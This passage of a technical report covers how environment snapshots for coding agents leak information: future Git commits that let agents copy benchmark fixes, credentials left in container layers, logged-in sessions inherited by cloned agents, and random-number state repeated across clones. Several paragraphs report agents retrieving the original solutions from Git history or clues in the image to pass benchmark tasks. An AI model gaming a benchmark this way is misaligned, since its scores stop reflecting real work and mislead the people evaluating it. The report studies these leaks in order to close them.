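In *SWE-Master* (2026), by contrast, the training environment intercepted attempts to retrieve fixes through Git and returned a warning. When the developers later lifted the restriction on Git commands, the model's score fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never learned to use the shortcut well, so its attempts were less successful than ordinary debugging.

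### Deleting the fix and checking that it is gone

Liu and colleagues remove the history when they prepare a container, before the agent starts. In the example with three commits, their procedure works as follows:

1. Detach the current position from `main`, so that deleting the branch does not lose track of A.
2. Delete every branch and tag, including `v2.0`.
3. Remove every remote.
4. Expire the whole reflog, which still mentions C.
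5. Run `git gc --prune=now`, which deletes B and C because nothing points to them any more.

The order matters because Git keeps any commit it can still reach from a branch, a tag or the reflog, so running the last step first would delete nothing.

Liu and colleagues let the run continue if a cleanup step fails, so that a slow cleanup can't stop it. But then nobody notices if the cleanup is missing, so they also check that no branches, tags or remotes remain. In an earlier run, this check showed after 240 training steps that the cleanup was missing.

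Even this check misses the case where the first four steps succeed and the fifth fails, which leaves no names but keeps B and C on the disk. Benchmark developers know the fix's hash from building the task, so they can look for the fix directly. The command `git cat-file -e`, followed by that hash, should fail in a container started from the finished image. If a recipe deletes commits in a later layer, the agent can't reach them, but they remain available to anyone who downloads the image.

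Another check is to rerun the benchmark and read what the agents did. The software company Superconductor builds tasks from its own code, and Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, found that 49 of 339 attempts had retrieved the original solution. The agent reused the solution directly in 32 attempts and consulted it while writing its own in the other 17. The company removed the later commit history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the code. In the new runs, Rajendhran found no trace of the original solutions or later commits, and the agent that had ranked first fell to eighth.

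Clues can also remain outside Git. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in `jq`, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of `jq` installed in the image, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

### What an agent loses with the older history

Programmers routinely read old commits to learn why a line exists or when a fault first appeared. Epoch AI argues that an agent should also have access to this history, but not to anything after the fix. Superconductor's cleanup keeps the earlier commits for this reason. Liu and colleagues keep the starting commit, along with its history, so that their software can still work out what the agent changed.

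Cursor's single new commit is easier to check because there is no other history to search, but the agent loses the old commit messages and can't compare earlier versions. Some tests and build tools also read a project's Git history, for instance to work out its version number. Cursor restores the original history for scoring, so the tests run as usual, but the agent has to work without it.

Older history can contain an answer too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security flaw in `bluemonday`, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history for a related issue number and found a commit that made the same change as the official fix. It copied that change almost line for line and called it "the fix pattern used before". If a bug has returned after an earlier repair, deleting only the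 later commits may leave the solution in the history.

The benchmark's developers prevent this by giving the agent a single commit. But on a real project, finding how a colleague fixed the same fault elsewhere would be good work. Whether to keep the older history therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test how well an agent can devise a fix or how well it can maintain a project with the records programmers normally have.

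## Credentials left in container images

A deleted password can stay in an image's layers, just as deleted Git commits can. Suppose a JavaScript project needs a package from a private registry, and a developer puts these three instructions in the Dockerfile:

```
COPY .npmrc .
RUN npm ci
RUN rm .npmrc
```

The package manager npm reads its settings from `.npmrc`, which here contains an API key that the registry accepts in place of a login. `COPY` puts the file in the image, `npm ci` uses the key to install the packages, and `rm` deletes the file. An agent that lists the directory in a running container won't find the file.

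But each instruction created its own layer. The `COPY` layer still contains `.npmrc`, with the key in plain text, and the `rm` layer contains only a marker that makes the container software hide the file. Registries serve every layer as a separate archive, so anyone who is allowed to download the image can fetch the `COPY` layer, unpack it and read the key without starting a container.

Valadon points out in *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* that installing the packages and deleting the key file in a single `RUN` instruction doesn't help, because `COPY` has already stored the file in a layer. A layer records the files as they stand when its instruction ends, so the key stays out of the layers only if one instruction fetches the file, uses it and deletes it.

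Likewise, if a setup agent creates a key file in a container and deletes it before the commit, the new layer doesn't include the file. But a setup tool that commits repeatedly, such as Repo2Run or SetupX, may commit the container while the file exists. If the tool later restarts from that commit, the file stays in a lower layer, even if the agent then deletes it.

### Where else the keys are

An image's configuration is much smaller than its layers and just as easy to download. An `ENV` instruction stores its value there. A developer passes a build argument to the build tool on the command line. Valadon shows that Docker writes the argument's value into the image's history, beside the command that ran with it, even though the argument looks temporary.

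Setup work in a shell leaves keys in other places. If an agent clones a private repository with a token in the web address, Git saves the address and token in `.git/config`. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026) reports a working GitHub token in that file in an image from a major semiconductor company. Git can also keep passwords in `.git-credentials`, and the AWS command-line tool keeps its keys in `.aws/credentials`, both as plain text in the home directory. A key typed at an interactive prompt may be in `.bash_history`. Browser profiles can hold cookies for logged-in sessions, and a memory snapshot also preserves any key a running process has loaded.

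Programs can copy a key into files that nobody thinks of as settings. In June 2024, researchers at the software company JFrog found a GitHub token with administrator access to the organisations that maintain Python and its package index, PyPI. Polkovnychenko (2024), in *Python Infrastructure Admin Token Leaked Through Docker Hub*, explains how it got into a public image. A developer had put the token in a source file for local testing, and Python saved a compiled copy of that file as a `.pyc` file. The developer's build script ran `git stash` before each build, which removed the token from the source file but not from the compiled one, and the build copied both files into the image. The token had been public since March 2023.

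Logs can also contain credentials. A model reads whatever its commands print, so a key that a script prints enters the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) says existing secret detectors don't cover this route. If the agent's software keeps a transcript inside the environment, the snapshot saves the key with it, even when no settings file contains the key.

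### The 2023 baseline

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023), from RWTH Aachen University, was the first large study of leaked secrets in container images. It covered 337,171 images. Most came from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, where the researchers searched for common technologies and for protocols used in industrial devices, then took one image from each repository. The rest came from 8,076 private registries open to anyone on the internet. The researchers sampled at most 250 MB of layers from each of these registries to limit the load on them.

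They searched the files and environment variables for text in the format of a private key or an API key. Most of the matches were worthless. The commonest was an example key from Amazon's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. The researchers therefore removed:

- private keys that software could not parse
- known test keys, and keys in directories full of test keys
- API keys containing words such as "EXAMPLE", runs such as "XXXX", or character sequences that turned up suspiciously often (one of these came from DNA data)
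- matches from rules too loose to trust

The remaining secrets were 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets, found in 8.5% of the images. They appeared in 9.0% of the images on Docker Hub and 6.3% of those in the private registries.

API secrets mostly entered the images through copied files, but commands created or fetched most of the private keys. About 30% of the private keys were in layers that installed the OpenSSH server. The installation generates a host key, which a server uses to prove its identity. Every container started from the image then shares that key instead of having its own, and everyone who downloads the image has it too. A setup agent that installs OpenSSH because a test needs it will therefore leave a private key in the image without handling any credentials itself.

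A public key can be computed from its private key, and servers send their public keys to anyone who connects. Dahlmanns and colleagues could therefore search a database of internet scans for the leaked keys they had found. In October 2022, 275,269 hosts were using 740 of those keys, and anyone with a host's private key could impersonate it. The researchers did not test the 3,158 API secrets because using other people's credentials would have broken their ethical rules, so it is not known how many worked.

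### Newer and larger scans

In late 2024, GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, examined the configurations of about 15 million Docker Hub images and the contents of 16 million layers. It took at most five images from each repository. *Fresh From the Docks*, its report on the study, describes 1.2 million different secrets in 3 million images, and 99% of the secrets were only in the layers. GitGuardian could automatically check about 500,000 of them with the services that issued them. About 100,000 worked, and these were in 170,000 images.

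Pagani and Ivanov, of the security company Binarly, chose more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, favouring popular ones, large companies, organisations that reward people for reporting security flaws, and those organisations' developers. They scanned every version of every image, including build instructions and compressed files, covering 350 TB of layers after removing duplicates. They confirmed that 199 of 98,816 candidate credentials worked. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic had issued 81 of these. Some of the working keys were powerful, including one with administrator access to 27 organisations' accounts on Terraform, a system for managing cloud infrastructure.

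They also repeated the search for private keys in use and found them on 200,262 hosts. But two keys built into Huawei and Ubee network devices accounted for roughly 80,000 of these hosts, and many of the SSH matches came from a public collection of known bad keys. An image that includes such a collection hasn't leaked anything new, so the host count is a poor measure of the harm images cause.

The highest rate of detected secrets comes from Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*. They ran the scanner TruffleHog on the 52,895 images that other images and users depend on most, and it detected a secret in 76.9% of them. They then checked 1,100 random detections by hand and found three that looked like live credentials, including an access token in an application's log. The other 99.7% were mostly package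 checksums and system metadata, along with test data and examples.

| Researchers | Images | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171, chosen by search term and from open registries | Matches left after filtering | 8.5% of images |
| GitGuardian | About 15 million, up to five per repository | All detected secrets | About 20% of images |
| GitGuardian | The same | Secrets that a service accepted | About 1.2% of images |
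| Pagani and Ivanov | All versions in over 90,000 chosen accounts | Credentials that a service accepted | 199 of 98,816 candidates |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 52,895 with the widest reach | Unfiltered matches | 76.9% of images |

### Why the rates disagree

The reported figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Kapelinski and colleagues present their 76.9% as a warning about scanners. They checked a sample of detections by hand, not a sample of images, so their results can't be used to convert that figure into a rate of affected images. Teams also define secrets differently. HashiCorp's *How to close attack vectors for exposed secrets in Docker* cites a scan by the news site Cybernews that found secrets in about 5,500 of 10,000 images, but Security Affairs' *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub* lists internal web addresses among those secrets.

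GitGuardian read only layers made by `COPY` and `ADD`, skipped those above 45 MB, and looked mainly at text files. This excludes the layers in which installing OpenSSH creates host keys, and it would have missed the Python token, which was in a compiled file. It probably also excludes most work by setup agents, because a committed layer comes from a shell session rather than a `COPY` instruction.

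Validity tests give the most reliable counts of leaked credentials, but these counts are lower bounds. Pagani and Ivanov's 199 credentials came from nine services, and a password for a company's own database has no public service to test it against. Tests also miss keys that no longer work, though these may have worked for months after the image was published. Organisations that pay for reports of security flaws may also leave fewer credentials in their images than the average Docker Hub user, which could explain part of the gap between 199 and 100,000.

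### Do agents add secrets?

None of these teams separated images configured by agents from images built by people, so the evidence about agents comes from code repositories. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of public GitHub commits co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). That doesn't prove the agent caused the difference. People who use Claude Code may write more programs that need API keys, and a person can paste a key into a commit that an agent helped write.

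Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a plausible way for an agent to copy a key into project files. An agent that has to connect a program to an outside service opens the project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep keys, to see what the key is called. The real key is then in the model's context, and the agent may write it into a new settings file or a test instead of a placeholder. Agents also need credentials for their own connections to tools. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and SecurityBrief reports that the instructions for MCP servers often recommend putting keys directly in configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in such files, 2,117 of them valid.

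These figures are only indirect evidence about snapshots, where the risk could well be higher because a committed container includes every file the agent changed outside mounted volumes, while a Git commit includes only the files someone added. Nobody has measured how often those changed files include a working key. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks for secret leakage even in ordinary development.

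### Keeping keys out

Docker's remedy for the `.npmrc` example is a secret mount. The developer removes the `COPY` and `rm` instructions and, if the project is in `/app`, writes `RUN --mount=type=secret,id=npmrc,target=/app/.npmrc npm ci`. The build tool makes the file available while that command runs and leaves its contents out of the layer. But the command can still copy the contents into another file that is saved in the layer. Valadon found public images whose recipes did this by writing a mounted secret to `.env`.

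In a multi-stage build, one stage uses the key to download and compile the software, and a later stage starts from a clean base image and copies in only the finished program. The published image has none of the first stage's layers. The key still leaks if the developer copies in the whole project directory, including `.env`, or if the compiled program contains the key. Pagani and Ivanov found GitHub tokens inside compiled programs. Neither method works for a container that an agent configures by hand and then commits, because there is no build recipe to define the mount or the stages.

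Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, recommends supplying keys as environment variables when the container starts. This is sound advice for a container that will be discarded, but it can backfire for a setup agent, because committing the container saves those variables, including the keys, in the image.

A token that expires soon after the container starts limits the damage if it ends up in a snapshot, but doesn't remove the danger entirely. GitLab gives each automated build job a token that stops working when the job ends, and Pagani and Ivanov found such tokens in published layers. The job uploads the image before it finishes, so an attacker who watches for new images can use the token until the job ends. The next build then publishes a new token. Someone who scans the image a day later sees only an expired token.

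The agent can also work without holding the key. In Docker's sandbox product, the environment variable contains only the text `proxy-managed`, and a program on the host adds the real key to requests as they leave. A snapshot of that sandbox therefore saves the placeholder instead of the real key. Keys in the project directory are still exposed, because the agent can read everything there. While the sandbox runs, the agent can also use whatever access the proxy grants.

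### What scanning can catch

A scan before publication should cover the configuration and every layer, because a scan of the final filesystem would miss a deleted `.npmrc`. It should also unpack archives and compiled files. Keys without a recognisable format are harder to detect. For example, older GitHub tokens are 40 hexadecimal characters long, so they look the same as Git commit hashes.

Pagani and Ivanov used a language model to judge from the surrounding text whether such strings were real secrets. They trained a small model on labels from a larger one and ran it without network access, so it could not send real keys elsewhere or try them out. On 100 cases that people had reviewed, half of them real secrets, it caught 94% of the secrets. That is useful for sorting candidates, but a missed secret could still open a production database.

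Testing whether a key works is a good way to decide what to fix first, as long as keys that can't be tested stay on the list. GitGuardian estimates in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that teams that prioritise only keys confirmed to work miss 46% of critical secrets.

### Revoking a published key

If a scan finds a working key in an image that is already public, the owner has to revoke the key, which means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Deleting the image from the registry isn't enough, because other people may have downloaded it, and any image built on top of it includes the same layer. Until the key is revoked, the service will accept it from anyone who has a copy.

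Many owners delete an exposed secret without revoking it. Morag looked at images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 and found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret within one or two days, but in most cases left the key active. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

The Python administrators revoked their token within 17 minutes of JFrog's report, then checked GitHub's audit logs and found no sign of misuse. Revoking a leaked host key takes more work, because the owner has to replace it on every server that uses it and, if a certificate authority has issued a certificate for it, have that certificate revoked. Clones that depend on an old API key will fail once it stops working. Their owner can give them a new key at start-up, but committing a clone after that could save the new key in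 an image too.

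## Logged-in sessions in hosted agent snapshots

A snapshot that contains no password or API key can still give a later agent access to someone's account. When a person logs in to a website, the server usually records a session and sends the browser a cookie that identifies it. The browser returns the cookie with every request, and the server treats the sender as the logged-in user. Command-line tools often keep a refresh token, which they exchange for a new short-lived access token whenever the old one expires.

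After a user enters a password, a site can still ask for a code from their phone or refuse an unfamiliar device. A cookie or refresh token comes from a login that has already passed those checks, so a clone that has one may not have to log in at all. Cognition's *Secrets & Site Cookies* explains how users can give its coding agent, Devin, the cookies for a site so that it starts out logged in. A session sometimes allows less than the password does. In Cognition's example, Amazon may let Devin fill a shopping cart with cookies alone but ask for the password at checkout.

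### A colleague's agent inherits a login

Suppose a developer at an online shop prepares an environment where agents will test the returns page. She needs test orders, so she opens the shop's admin site in the environment's browser, types her password and approves the login on her phone. She creates the orders, installs the remaining packages and takes a snapshot that includes memory.

That afternoon a colleague starts an agent from the snapshot and asks it to cancel the old test orders. His own account can only view orders on the admin site, but the agent's browser sends the developer's cookie, so the server gives the agent her permissions. If the agent cancels some real orders by mistake, the cancellations will appear under the developer's name in the site's log. Restoring the snapshot won't bring the orders back, because the snapshot doesn't cover the admin site.

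Logging out would have prevented this if the server then ended the session, because the clone sends the same session identifier. Closing her own browser would not have prevented it. Changing her password would help only if the site also ends existing sessions. Deleting the snapshot would prevent new clones but leave the running one logged in.

E2B lists "Sharing state" among the uses of its snapshots, in which one user or agent configures an environment interactively and others start from that exact state. People also sign in to tools inside these environments. For example, E2B tells users to open an interactive terminal to log in when they install Devin's command-line tool in a sandbox.

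### What six services save

The rules below come from the companies' documentation: OpenAI's *Cloud environments* for its coding agent Codex, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* for Claude Code, Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* and *Secrets & Network*, Cognition's *Devin environment setup* and related guides, and the snapshot guides from E2B and Google Cloud. The documents are undated, so the table gives the dates of the copies used, all from 2026.

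| Service | Copy | What it saves | How long it lasts | Who can start from it | Setup secrets during the agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | 3 June | The container's state after the setup script; memory not mentioned | Up to 12 hours | On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment | Removed first; copies in files not mentioned |
| Claude Code cloud | 28 July | Files only, after the setup script | About seven days | Its creator, or all members if an administrator shares it | No secrets store; environment variables stay readable |
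| Cursor | 3 September, 29 October | Disk only, after the install script | Until 90 days pass without use | One user or a team | Runtime secrets yes, build secrets no |
| Devin | 23–27 November | A bootable machine image | Replaced about every 24 hours on Linux, unless pinned | Every session in the organisation | Yes, for commands that need them; build-only secrets no |
| E2B | 11 August | Files and memory by default, on request | Not stated; the user can delete it | "Others"; access rules not stated | Not stated |
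| Google Agent Platform | 27 May | Files and memory, on request | A lifetime that the user can set | Not stated | Not stated |

The services also discard old environments for different reasons. Codex rebuilds if the user changes the setup script, the maintenance script, an environment variable or a secret. Claude Code rebuilds after a change to the setup script or the allowed network hosts, but Anthropic doesn't list environment variables as a trigger. If a Claude Code setup script copied a variable's value into a file, the old value could stay there for about a week after the user changed the variable. Anthropic also lets users archive an environment but not delete it, and doesn't say what happens to the saved files.

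Cognition builds a new Devin snapshot every day and whenever a user saves a change to the setup instructions. A user can stop the daily builds by pinning a snapshot less than seven days old. Cursor's setup guide doesn't list what triggers a new build, but if a build fails, agents continue to start from the last successful one. The documentation for E2B and Google's Agent Platform lists no event that automatically invalidates a snapshot, although Google Cloud won't restore one into an environment with a different container image.

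None of these triggers depends on whether a saved login is still valid or whether its owner still works for the company. Cursor's retention rule makes this worse, because a snapshot's expiry moves another 90 days into the future every time an agent starts from it. A team that uses a snapshot every month could therefore keep a login in it indefinitely. Cursor also doesn't let users delete snapshots on demand. The reliable remedy is to end the session at the service that issued it.

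Google's other product, Agent Sandbox on its Kubernetes service GKE, lets customers choose which environments receive a snapshot. In Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* (copy of 10 November 2026), the example policy groups snapshots by a label unique to each sandbox, so each sandbox restores only from its own snapshots. *Agent Sandbox* (copy of 24 October) explains that this grouping is a policy choice. A policy that grouped snapshots by the template's label instead would pass any login in one prepared sandbox to the whole pool.

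The setup in the same GKE tutorial stores snapshots in the customer's cloud storage. The tutorial describes folder permissions that limit a sandbox to its own snapshots, but its commands give the sandboxes' service account read and write access to the whole storage bucket. An agent that can use this account could read memory saved from other sandboxes.

### Copies that outlive the variable

OpenAI removes secrets from Codex before the agent starts, so the agent can't read them as environment variables. But a setup program receives its own copy of a variable and can write it to a file on disk, and removing the variable afterwards doesn't change that file.

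In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer describes a setup script that adds a GitHub token to Git's global configuration, then downloads a project's private dependencies. The developer reported that Codex was failing to supply secrets at the time. When Codex does supply the token, the shell substitutes it for the variable's name, and Git writes it to `.gitconfig`. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex looks for such files before it starts the agent. It also recommends writing variables to the shell's start-up file, `.bashrc`, if they need to last into the agent's run, which puts a secret on disk if the variable contains one.

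Cognition is more explicit about the problem, but its advice is inconsistent. Its *Blueprint reference*, the manual for Devin's setup instructions, says that credentials are "never baked into saved machine images", then warns that secrets written to files such as `.npmrc` will be. It suggests `$ENVRC`, a file of variables that Devin loads into later sessions, as an alternative to writing credentials to disk. Cognition's template library tells users to keep credentials out of persistent files, including `$ENVRC`. Both copies date from 26 November 2026. The template library's advice is safer, because Devin's cleanup removes only the secret files that Devin itself created.

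The library solves this by saving the variable's name instead of its value. The package managers npm, Maven and Gradle can read a settings file containing a reference such as `${REGISTRY_TOKEN}` and look up the token when they run. A developer who writes this file from a shell script must quote the reference so that the shell doesn't replace it with the real token. The Python installer pip doesn't expand variables in its settings file, so it has to get the credential from its environment.

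Rebuilding may not remove a credential that is on disk. Devin can speed up a build by starting from the previous snapshot and updating only the dependencies of unchanged projects, and Cursor's install script may also run on a previously prepared disk. Older Devin templates wrote credentials to files. Cognition tells people who used those templates to delete the files, rebuild from a clean base and replace any credential that a snapshot may have captured.

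### Restoring a browser from memory

Restoring a memory snapshot of a running browser brings back login state that can be lost when the environment reboots from disk. This includes cookies without an expiry date, which browsers usually discard when they close, and access tokens that some web applications keep only in the page's memory.

Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save browsers this way to train agents that use graphical interfaces. A more capable model first completes a task, and the system saves the environment between its actions. The agent in training can then practise a difficult step repeatedly without repeating the earlier ones. On MobileGym, a collection of simulated phone tasks, restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds to replay ten actions. On the computer-use tasks in CUA-Gym-Hub, the times were 3.21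 and 11.3 seconds. Replay can also end on a different screen because page-load and animation times vary.

The system saves each container with Podman and CRIU. CRIU captures the browser's memory, including the JavaScript heap, where a page's scripts keep their working data. Podman adds the files that changed in the container. The original container can continue running.

Chai and colleagues close existing TCP connections during a restore so that each attempt can open its own. Both ends of a TCP connection track how much data they have exchanged. If the original browser keeps running after the checkpoint, the server's count moves ahead of the saved one. Two clones also can't both continue the same exchange. On a site with a login, closing the connection doesn't log the user out, because each restored browser would reconnect and send the same cookie.

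After a restore, the system checks that the application's backend responds and that it can take a screenshot. Other tests compare what the agent sees and how the task is scored before and after the restore. Chai and colleagues warn that these checks don't prove that the complete state is the same, or that later execution will match when it depends on external services or delayed events. For example, a restored page could still show a user's account after the server had ended the session. The screenshot would look right, and the login page would appear only at the next click.

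### Signing in afresh

Saved logins are useful when signing in requires a person. Anthropic doesn't support AWS single sign-on in Claude Code's cloud sessions because it needs a browser login, which can't run there. With a saved session, an agent can start work overnight without waiting for someone to approve a prompt on a phone.

Devin's browser is available while an agent is working but not while the service builds a snapshot, and changes made during a session aren't saved to the snapshot. Cognition therefore suggests a script that logs in when needed. For sites that require a code from an authenticator app, the user can also store the secret from which the app calculates its codes. This keeps the login out of the snapshot, but it gives the agent more access than a cookie would, because the agent can start new sessions until somebody changes the password and authenticator secret. Cognition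 recommends separate accounts for Devin and advises against giving it the authenticator secret for a personal account.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a credential proxy to keep the user's real GitHub token out of the environment, as Docker's sandbox does with API keys. Git uses a substitute credential with limited rights, which the proxy checks and replaces with the real token. The proxy lets the agent push only to its current branch and limits GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session. A copied GitHub cookie would have neither restriction. The proxy works only with programs whose requests it can rewrite, so a script that reads the GitHub token directly gets only the placeholder `proxy-injected`.

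OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (copy of 10 September 2026) recommends a similar proxy for agents built with its API. The sandbox still needs one key to connect to OpenAI, and the agent can read it, but that key can't authorise anything else. The agent's code can also read any secret injected into the sandbox, even one from a secrets manager.

Short-lived tokens suit services that a proxy doesn't cover. Cursor can give an agent temporary AWS credentials that expire after an hour, and it refreshes them when the agent wakes, so a new clone gets its own. Cursor's agents can also request a signed identity token from a local service and exchange it for access to other cloud providers. Install scripts can use the same service. Short lifetimes limit the risk from tokens saved in old copies, but a malicious package could keep requesting new ones while the environment is running.

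Expiry also makes some saved logins impractical. Tokens for AWS CodeArtifact, a package registry, normally last 12 hours, while Devin's Linux snapshot lasts about 24 hours. An agent relying on a token saved during the build would lose access about halfway through that period.

Developers can sometimes avoid repeated logins without saving credentials in an image. aibox's *OpenAI Codex CLI* describes a container setup that keeps Codex's login file in a host directory and mounts it into each rebuilt container, so the developer signs in only once. The committed image doesn't contain the file because a container commit leaves out mounted volumes. The agent can still read the file while it runs.

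A saved login may be worth the risk in a private snapshot if it belongs to a test account with few permissions. It is a poor choice for a snapshot that colleagues use, because their agents should act with their own permissions and appear under their own names in the logs. A snapshot can also be shared without the person who logged in choosing to share it. All Devin sessions on the same platform in an organisation start from one snapshot, and Codex shares its caches among users on business plans. A developer who has to sign in during setup should log out on the site itself before saving the environment, then check that the login page appears in a test clone.

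## Random numbers and identities in cloned memory

A memory snapshot copies the hidden state from which programs produce random numbers, so two clones of one snapshot can produce the same numbers. Programs use random numbers to label database records, create encryption keys and spread out repeated requests, all of which depend on different machines producing different numbers.

### From a seed to a stream of numbers

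*Random generator state cloning*, from the documentation of the encryption library Mbed TLS, describes a cryptographic random-number generator as having two parts. A seeding process collects entropy, or unpredictable input such as the exact timing of hardware events, to produce a seed. An algorithm then turns the seed into as many random-looking numbers as programs request. This algorithm is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same output.

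Suppose a toy generator stores one number from 0 to 15. At each request, it multiplies the number by 5, adds 3 and divides by 16. The remainder is both the output and the new state. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If a snapshot saves the state 7, every clone will produce the same sequence. If one of two clones takes in new entropy after its first output, say by adding 4 to its state, it continues with 5 and 12 while the other continues with 1 and 8, but both have already used 6.

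A real generator has a much larger state and scrambles its output, so an observer can't work backwards from the output to the state. This doesn't protect clones. Mbed TLS warns that an attacker could connect to one clone, collect random values it sends openly, and use them to attack a secret that another clone generated from the same state.

A snapshot that saves only files mostly avoids the problem, because each program starts afresh and reseeds. One exception is the seed file that some systems save to provide entropy at the next boot. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, an older guide, recommends deleting this file before taking a snapshot. On devices with no other source of entropy, two clones that reseed from the same file end up in the same new state. Mbed TLS therefore tells developers to mix in a value unique to each clone.

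### Duplicate identifiers

Many programs label records and requests with a version 4 UUID, a 128-bit identifier with 122 random bits. A set of *n* such identifiers contains about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^122. The chance of any match is therefore about *n*²/2^123, provided this is far below 1. If a thousand independent machines each generate a million UUIDs, the chance that any two of the billion match is about one in 10 billion billion.

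If the thousand machines are clones with the same generator state and request values in step, they produce only a million different UUIDs, each a thousand times. A collision is certain as soon as a second clone generates its first UUID. Clones that fall out of step can still produce duplicates, because a clone that has generated three extra UUIDs is just three places ahead in the same stream, and the others will reach the same values later.

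*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from Amazon, describes how duplicates can make two customers' requests appear as one in a log or give two database records the same key. Some services also use a UUID to recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who presses "pay" twice is charged only once. If two clones send different orders with the same UUID, the service may treat the second as a repeat and never process it.

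Programs also add random delays before retrying a failed request, so that an overloaded server doesn't receive all the retries at once. Clones that generate the same delays can retry together and overload it again.

Repeated random numbers are sometimes useful, such as when a developer comparing two agents wants a simulated customer to behave identically in both clones. Giving the simulation its own fixed seed is safer than letting the whole environment repeat its random numbers, because the encryption software still needs fresh ones.

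### Two messages encrypted with the same keystream

Some ciphers use a secret key and a number called a nonce to produce a stream of bits, the keystream. They encrypt a message by XORing it with the keystream, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a different nonce, because reusing a nonce with that key produces the same keystream.

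Suppose two clones inherit a key from memory and both generate the same nonce. One encrypts message *p*₁ and the other encrypts *p*₂, using keystream *k*:

*c*₁ = *p*₁ XOR *k*

*c*₂ = *p*₂ XOR *k*

An observer who combines the two encrypted messages gets:

*c*₁ XOR *c*₂ = *p*₁ XOR *p*₂

The keystream cancels out because anything XORed with itself is zero. If the messages are "pay 100" and "pay 900", the result is zero everywhere except at the first digit, where standard text encoding gives 8. An observer who knows that this position holds a digit can tell that the two digits are either 0 and 8 or 1 and 9. An observer who knows one whole message can calculate the other.

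Nonce reuse affects two widely used encryption modes, counter mode and Galois/counter mode (GCM). GCM also protects messages against alteration, and reusing a nonce can let an attacker forge them. Many protocols send the nonce unencrypted, so an attacker can easily see when it repeats. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* quotes a US government standard that calls avoiding repeats "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

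A GCM nonce must be unique but doesn't have to be random, so a program can use a counter. But if the counter is in saved memory, both clones continue from the same number and repeat nonces. Adding an identifier unique to each clone to the nonce prevents this. AES-GCM-SIV is another option. It is designed so that a repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages were identical, but many programs still use the older modes.

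### From reset attacks to Amazon's proposals

Garfinkel and Rosenblum first suggested that restoring a virtual machine could make it reuse random numbers. Ristenpart and Yilek then demonstrated the problem in programs such as the Apache web server, whose cryptographic protection failed when they resumed the virtual machine several times from one snapshot. They called such flaws reset vulnerabilities and proposed that programs take fresh random bytes from the operating system after a restore.

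In 2014, Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues showed in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* that the operating system's random bytes could also repeat after a snapshot was restored. Linux gathered event timings in one store and moved them through a second before using them for `/dev/urandom`, the file from which programs read random bytes, so a program could read from the file after a restore before any new timings had reached it.

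The researchers repeatedly restored virtual machines and read 512 bits at a time from the random number generator. A match that long between two restores means the generator was in the same state both times. On the virtualisation platform Xen, seven of eight usable snapshots repeated at least one output, for up to 1.7 seconds after the restore. In another test, the researchers first drained Linux's store of entropy, which then passed none on until its entropy estimate reached 192 bits. On VMware, another virtualisation platform, every snapshot taken in this condition repeated its output for the full 30 seconds of the test.

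The drained condition also arose in ordinary use. Logging in over SSH to prepare a machine for its snapshot usually brought the entropy estimate below 192 bits, because every new process used up some entropy. A developer who logs in to configure an agent's environment does much the same thing.

Everspaugh and colleagues designed a replacement generator, Whirlwind. For each output, it hashes its stored state with a request counter, the processor's current cycle count and, where available, a number from the processor's hardware generator. After a restore, it runs a short loop of varying length to collect new timing differences. In their own tests, Whirlwind had none of the faults they had found in Linux, but they called for more analysis before widespread use.

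Their tests used Linux kernels of the time, without a hardware random number generator, so the repeat rates don't describe a current server. Brooker says in *Lambda Snapstart, and snapshots as a tool for system builders* that cloning causes no problem for programs that rely on hardware random numbers. It causes problems for software that generates many numbers from an old seed.

Amazon's engineers took up the problem because they wanted to use snapshots in AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Loading and initialising that code could take up to 60 seconds, while Firecracker could restore a prepared virtual machine in as little as 4 milliseconds. Their 2021 paper explains that reseeding Linux would not be enough, because many programs have their own generator, which takes a seed from Linux at start-up and may not take another for a long time. Cloned machines can therefore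 produce the same random numbers even if Amazon reseeds Linux correctly and the customer uses a cryptographic generator.

The engineers proposed two remedies. In the first, a program marks part of its memory to be erased before the machine is suspended. If a random number generator finds zeros there after a restore, it reseeds. The second, SysGenId, is a counter that goes up after each restore. Programs acknowledge the change once they have adapted to it, and the service can wait for all of them before sending the machine a request.

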